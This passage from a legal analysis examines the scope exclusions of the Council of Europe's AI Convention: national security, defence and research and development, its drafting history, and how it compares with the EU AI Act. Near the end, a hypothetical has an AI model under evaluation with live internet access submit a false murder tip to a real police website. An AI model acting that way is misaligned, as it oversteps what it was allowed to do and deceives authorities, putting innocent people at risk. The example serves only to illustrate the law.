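If the police use the system to find burglars, the Convention applies. The state needs measures to oversee the system and assess its risks, and a traveller the police wrongly stop must be able to complain. If the government considers a particular use of face recognition incompatible with human rights, it must also assess whether to ban or suspend that use.

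If an intelligence service uses the same cameras to follow a suspected foreign agent, the government does not have to apply any of these rules. In a Council of Europe member state, the surveillance must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, and a traveller who found out about it could eventually take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. In Canada or Japan, a traveller would have to rely mainly on the national courts.

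Whether the exclusion applies depends more on the purpose of an activity than on the agency that carries it out. If the intelligence service runs a search to help detectives catch a burglar, the Convention appears to cover that search under the explanatory report's rule on dual use. If the police look for a suspected terrorist, the government may claim the exclusion on national security grounds. Müller, who followed the negotiations on both the AI Act and the Convention, told the website Democracy Technologies that states could make this argument for border control, predicting terrorism and surveillance of public space. Under the explanatory report, the Convention still covers ordinary policing, but the government is the first to decide what counts as ordinary.

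The Convention does not apply when an army installs the system at the gate of a base, because that is national defence. The work of soldiers who patrol the station after a bomb attack is harder to classify. The Convention applies if the work counts as policing, applying it is optional if the work counts as national security, and it does not apply if the work counts as defence.

These results are the same if the state hires a company to run the cameras. Stoyanova explains that the general law of state responsibility treats a company's conduct as the state's when the company exercises public powers delegated to it or acts under the state's instructions, direction or control. A contractor working for the police therefore falls under Article 3(1)(a). A contractor working for the intelligence service is covered by the same exclusion as the service, and one working for the army on a defence matter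 is outside the treaty.

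## The exclusion for research and development

Unlike the permanent exclusion for defence, the exclusion for research and development ends once a system is made available for use. Under Article 3(3), the Convention "shall not apply" to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" are carried out in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

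### What the exclusion covers

Article 3(3) applies to public bodies as well as companies. A government that wants rules for the design stage can adopt them under its own law, but the Convention does not require it to.

The treaty does not define "available for use". The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists eight typical stages in the life of an AI system: planning and design, data collection, development, testing, supply or "making the systems available for use", deployment, operation and retirement. On this list, a system can become available before anyone deploys it. According to the report, the stages may start again after substantial changes, so a major new version of a released system could arguably count as unreleased. The report does not specify how large the change must be.

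A welfare ministry might build a program to detect benefit fraud. The Convention does not apply while its engineers design the program and test it on invented claims. If they run it on current claims and pass names to investigators, someone could lose their income because of a mistake, so the testing exception applies and the work falls under the Convention. The exclusion ends when the finished program becomes available to the ministry's staff. According to the explanatory report, the program would then have to comply "in principle" with the Convention, including in its design and development.

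The exclusion in Article 3(3) makes little difference to testing. Article 3(1) already limits the Convention to activities that could interfere with the three values it protects, so it would not cover a harmless test. The exclusion matters more for other work before release, such as deciding what to build, collecting data and training a model.

It is less clear whether a risky test brings all research and development on that system under the Convention, or only the test itself. The explanatory report supports the wider reading, because it treats the absence of risky testing as a condition of the whole exemption.

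### Safe innovation and the exchange of information

Article 3(3) applies "without prejudice to" two other provisions, which therefore cover research even when the rest of the treaty does not.

Article 13, on safe innovation, calls on each party to enable "controlled environments", which regulators often call sandboxes, where developers can build and test AI systems under official supervision. The obligation is weak because the article only calls on governments to act "as appropriate", so a government that set up no sandbox would probably not breach it.

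Article 25(2) has firmer wording. The parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research. If a laboratory in one country discovered a dangerous flaw, its government would have a reason under the treaty to warn the others. But the article does not require governments to make developers report such discoveries, so a government may not know about the flaw.

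### From the early drafts to the final text

The early drafts had a much wider scope. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 6 January and published in February, covered the design, development and application of AI systems. Global Partners Digital welcomed the prospect of a common framework for all these stages in its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023). The committee's chair had prepared the draft with the support of Bartholin's secretariat, but this does not show that Bartholin preferred the wider scope.

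The chair and the secretariat also prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. It combined new proposals by the chair with provisions that the delegates had provisionally agreed. Earlier drafts had a separate category of "AI provider", which made it easier to place duties on developers, but this draft dropped it.

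By 18 December 2023, after a second reading, the delegates still had not agreed on research. The Council of Europe's draft of that date contained four competing proposals:

- The Convention would not apply to research and development unless someone tested or otherwise used the system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- The exclusion would also fall away if the design or development of the system carried such a risk.
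- The Convention would apply to the whole lifecycle but would not prevent research that complied with national law.
- Research involved in designing, developing, using or decommissioning AI would expressly fall within the scope.

The final text is closest to the first proposal, but it narrows the exclusion to systems not yet available for use and preserves Articles 13 and 25(2). It also replaces "tested or otherwise used" with "testing or similar activities", which may narrow the exception too.

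The second proposal would have made the most practical difference. Under it, a company's collection of private medical records to train a model could count as risky development even if nobody ever tested the model on a patient. Under the final text, a lawyer would have to argue that collecting data is "similar" to testing. The explanatory report does not help that argument, because it lists the two as separate stages.

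### The dispute over design-stage duties

Civil society groups wanted the duties to cover the entire lifecycle. According to Hoxtell, they argued that leaving out early research would weaken accountability and let developers build harmful systems without scrutiny. Some also called for mandatory human rights assessments at the design stage, especially for high-risk systems and those meant for the public sector. In its opinion on the draft, PACE recalled that it, too, had asked for a treaty covering the whole lifecycle.

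Government officials broadly resisted detailed rules on research because they feared these would stifle innovation. They held that the treaty should focus on the use of AI because that is where the risks to rights materialise. Hoxtell describes this as a minor dispute compared with those over companies and national security. Negotiators remember it taking a lot of time, and Fairchild told the EuroDIG audience that delegates had spent long hours on how to shield research from regulation while still respecting rights. Both accounts can be true, since a question can take many hours without threatening the whole agreement.

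At the IGF session, Mauricio Gibson, a British official, presented the research clause as an achievement. A speaker whom the captions do not name, but who was evidently Gibson, later explained that the clause does not exclude all research. He said researchers can continue work that might affect human rights if they have the necessary safeguards. This is a fair description, because the exception makes the Convention apply to risky tests but does not ban them.

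Hernández Ramos rejected the idea that governments must choose between innovation and rights. He compared research that disregards human rights to driving a car into people to show how strong its metal is. Schneider disagreed, saying as an economist that competition gives companies an incentive to go as far as the law allows. His point supports early checks more than it supports an exclusion, although he did not draw this conclusion.

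Bartholin does not appear to have commented publicly on the research exclusion, so it isn't known whether he accepted the officials' argument that harm arises when a system is used. The argument works well for credit scoring, since a bank can't refuse anyone a loan based on a scoring system until it adopts one. It works less well for privacy, because a developer can violate people's privacy by collecting data for a product that never reaches the market.

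### How the EU AI Act treats research

The EU AI Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

The first of these resembles Article 3(3) of the Convention, but the exceptions to them work differently. The AI Act's exception depends on where the test takes place, while the Convention's depends on what the test could do to people. A developer who tests a diagnostic tool in the laboratory on stolen medical records is not testing in real-world conditions, but could well interfere with the patients' privacy. The Convention's exception is wider in that respect. The AI Act's is easier to apply, and for high-risk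 systems the Act provides for a national authority to approve the plan for a real-world test.

The Convention has no equivalent to Article 2(6) of the AI Act. If a university develops a model purely for research and shares it with other laboratories, the AI Act can continue to exempt it. Under the Convention, however, the model is arguably available for use, so the research exclusion no longer covers it.

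### Whether anyone checks before release

The lawyers Babická and Giacomin object that Article 3(3) prevents an initial check on whether a technology complies with human rights, so developers could create systems that violate those rights by default. They recommend that governments apply the Convention to research as far as possible.

Their summary of Article 3(3) leaves out the testing exception, which makes the exclusion look wider than it is. They complain that the Convention does not clarify how to identify potentially harmful activities. This is a reasonable criticism of the exception they left out.

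The exception answers part of their objection because it covers trials on real people or with real consequences, which are probably the most dangerous part of research. Article 16(2)(g) also helps, since parties must require testing "where appropriate" before a system is first made available. But this rule applies to private developers only in countries that choose to extend the treaty's standards to companies.

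Neither provision covers the choices that developers make at the start. A company could decide to build software that infers people's sexual orientation from photographs, train it, and test it on artificial faces. The Convention would probably not apply until the company released the software or tested it on real people. By then the company would have spent money on the product and have a strong reason to defend it. The explanatory report says that a released system must also comply in its design, which allows a late check. But the report is not binding, and its phrase "in principle" leaves room for exceptions.

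The treaty does not specify who decides whether a test is risky. The explanatory report leaves risk assessment to each party, but in practice the developer will usually decide first, because it may be the only one that knows about the test. The rule is also somewhat circular, because someone has to assess a test to find out whether the Convention applies, but the treaty's duty to have risks assessed arises only if it does. A government could solve this with a law that makes developers screen their tests and report the doubtful ones, which the Convention allows but does not require.

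### A false tip to a police website

Suppose an American company gives an AI model live internet access during an evaluation, and the model submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website. The police ignore the tip, and the company learns of it only weeks later.

The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so the treaty's duties do not bind it. Even if it ratified the treaty, those duties would not bind the company directly. No treaty body has yet applied Article 3(3), so the following example only illustrates its wording.

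If the company had already released the model, the research exclusion would not cover the false tip. Article 3(3) exempts work on systems that are not yet available, and running an evaluation is not enough for a developer to qualify. But because the developer is a private company, the United States could choose its own measures to address the risk even if it had joined the treaty.

If the company had not yet released the model, the testing exception would probably apply, because false information in a murder inquiry could lead the police to an innocent person. It would not matter that the police ignored the tip, since the exception requires only a potential to interfere. The company could reply that it never meant the model to contact the police, but under Article 3(3) the exception depends on how the testing was carried out, which included live internet access. The same evaluation on a simulated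 copy of the website would probably have stayed within the exclusion.

This reasoning is much easier in hindsight. Before the evaluation, the company would have had to foresee that a model with internet access might contact the police, and no outside body would have had to review its judgement. Article 25(2) would not have required the company to warn the police sooner either, because it covers exchanges between governments, not warnings from a company to the people affected.

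### Models used only by their developer

A developer may let its own staff use a model before anyone else can, and it is unclear whether such a model is "available for use". The explanatory report pairs the phrase with "supply", which suggests that the developer must provide the model to someone else. But Article 3(3) does not mention the public or the market, and a model that hundreds of employees use every day is available in the ordinary sense of the word. The AI Act is clearer for AI systems, since its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use.

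Which reading is correct will often not matter, because Article 3(3) excludes only research and development activities. A company that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants is not doing research on the model, so the Convention's ordinary rules for private companies would apply to that use.

The difficult case is a developer that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one. The exclusion seems to cover this work even if the first model counts as available, because the research is on the next model, which is not yet available. The testing exception would apply if the work included tests that could affect people outside the company, but the developer would again be the first to decide whether they could.
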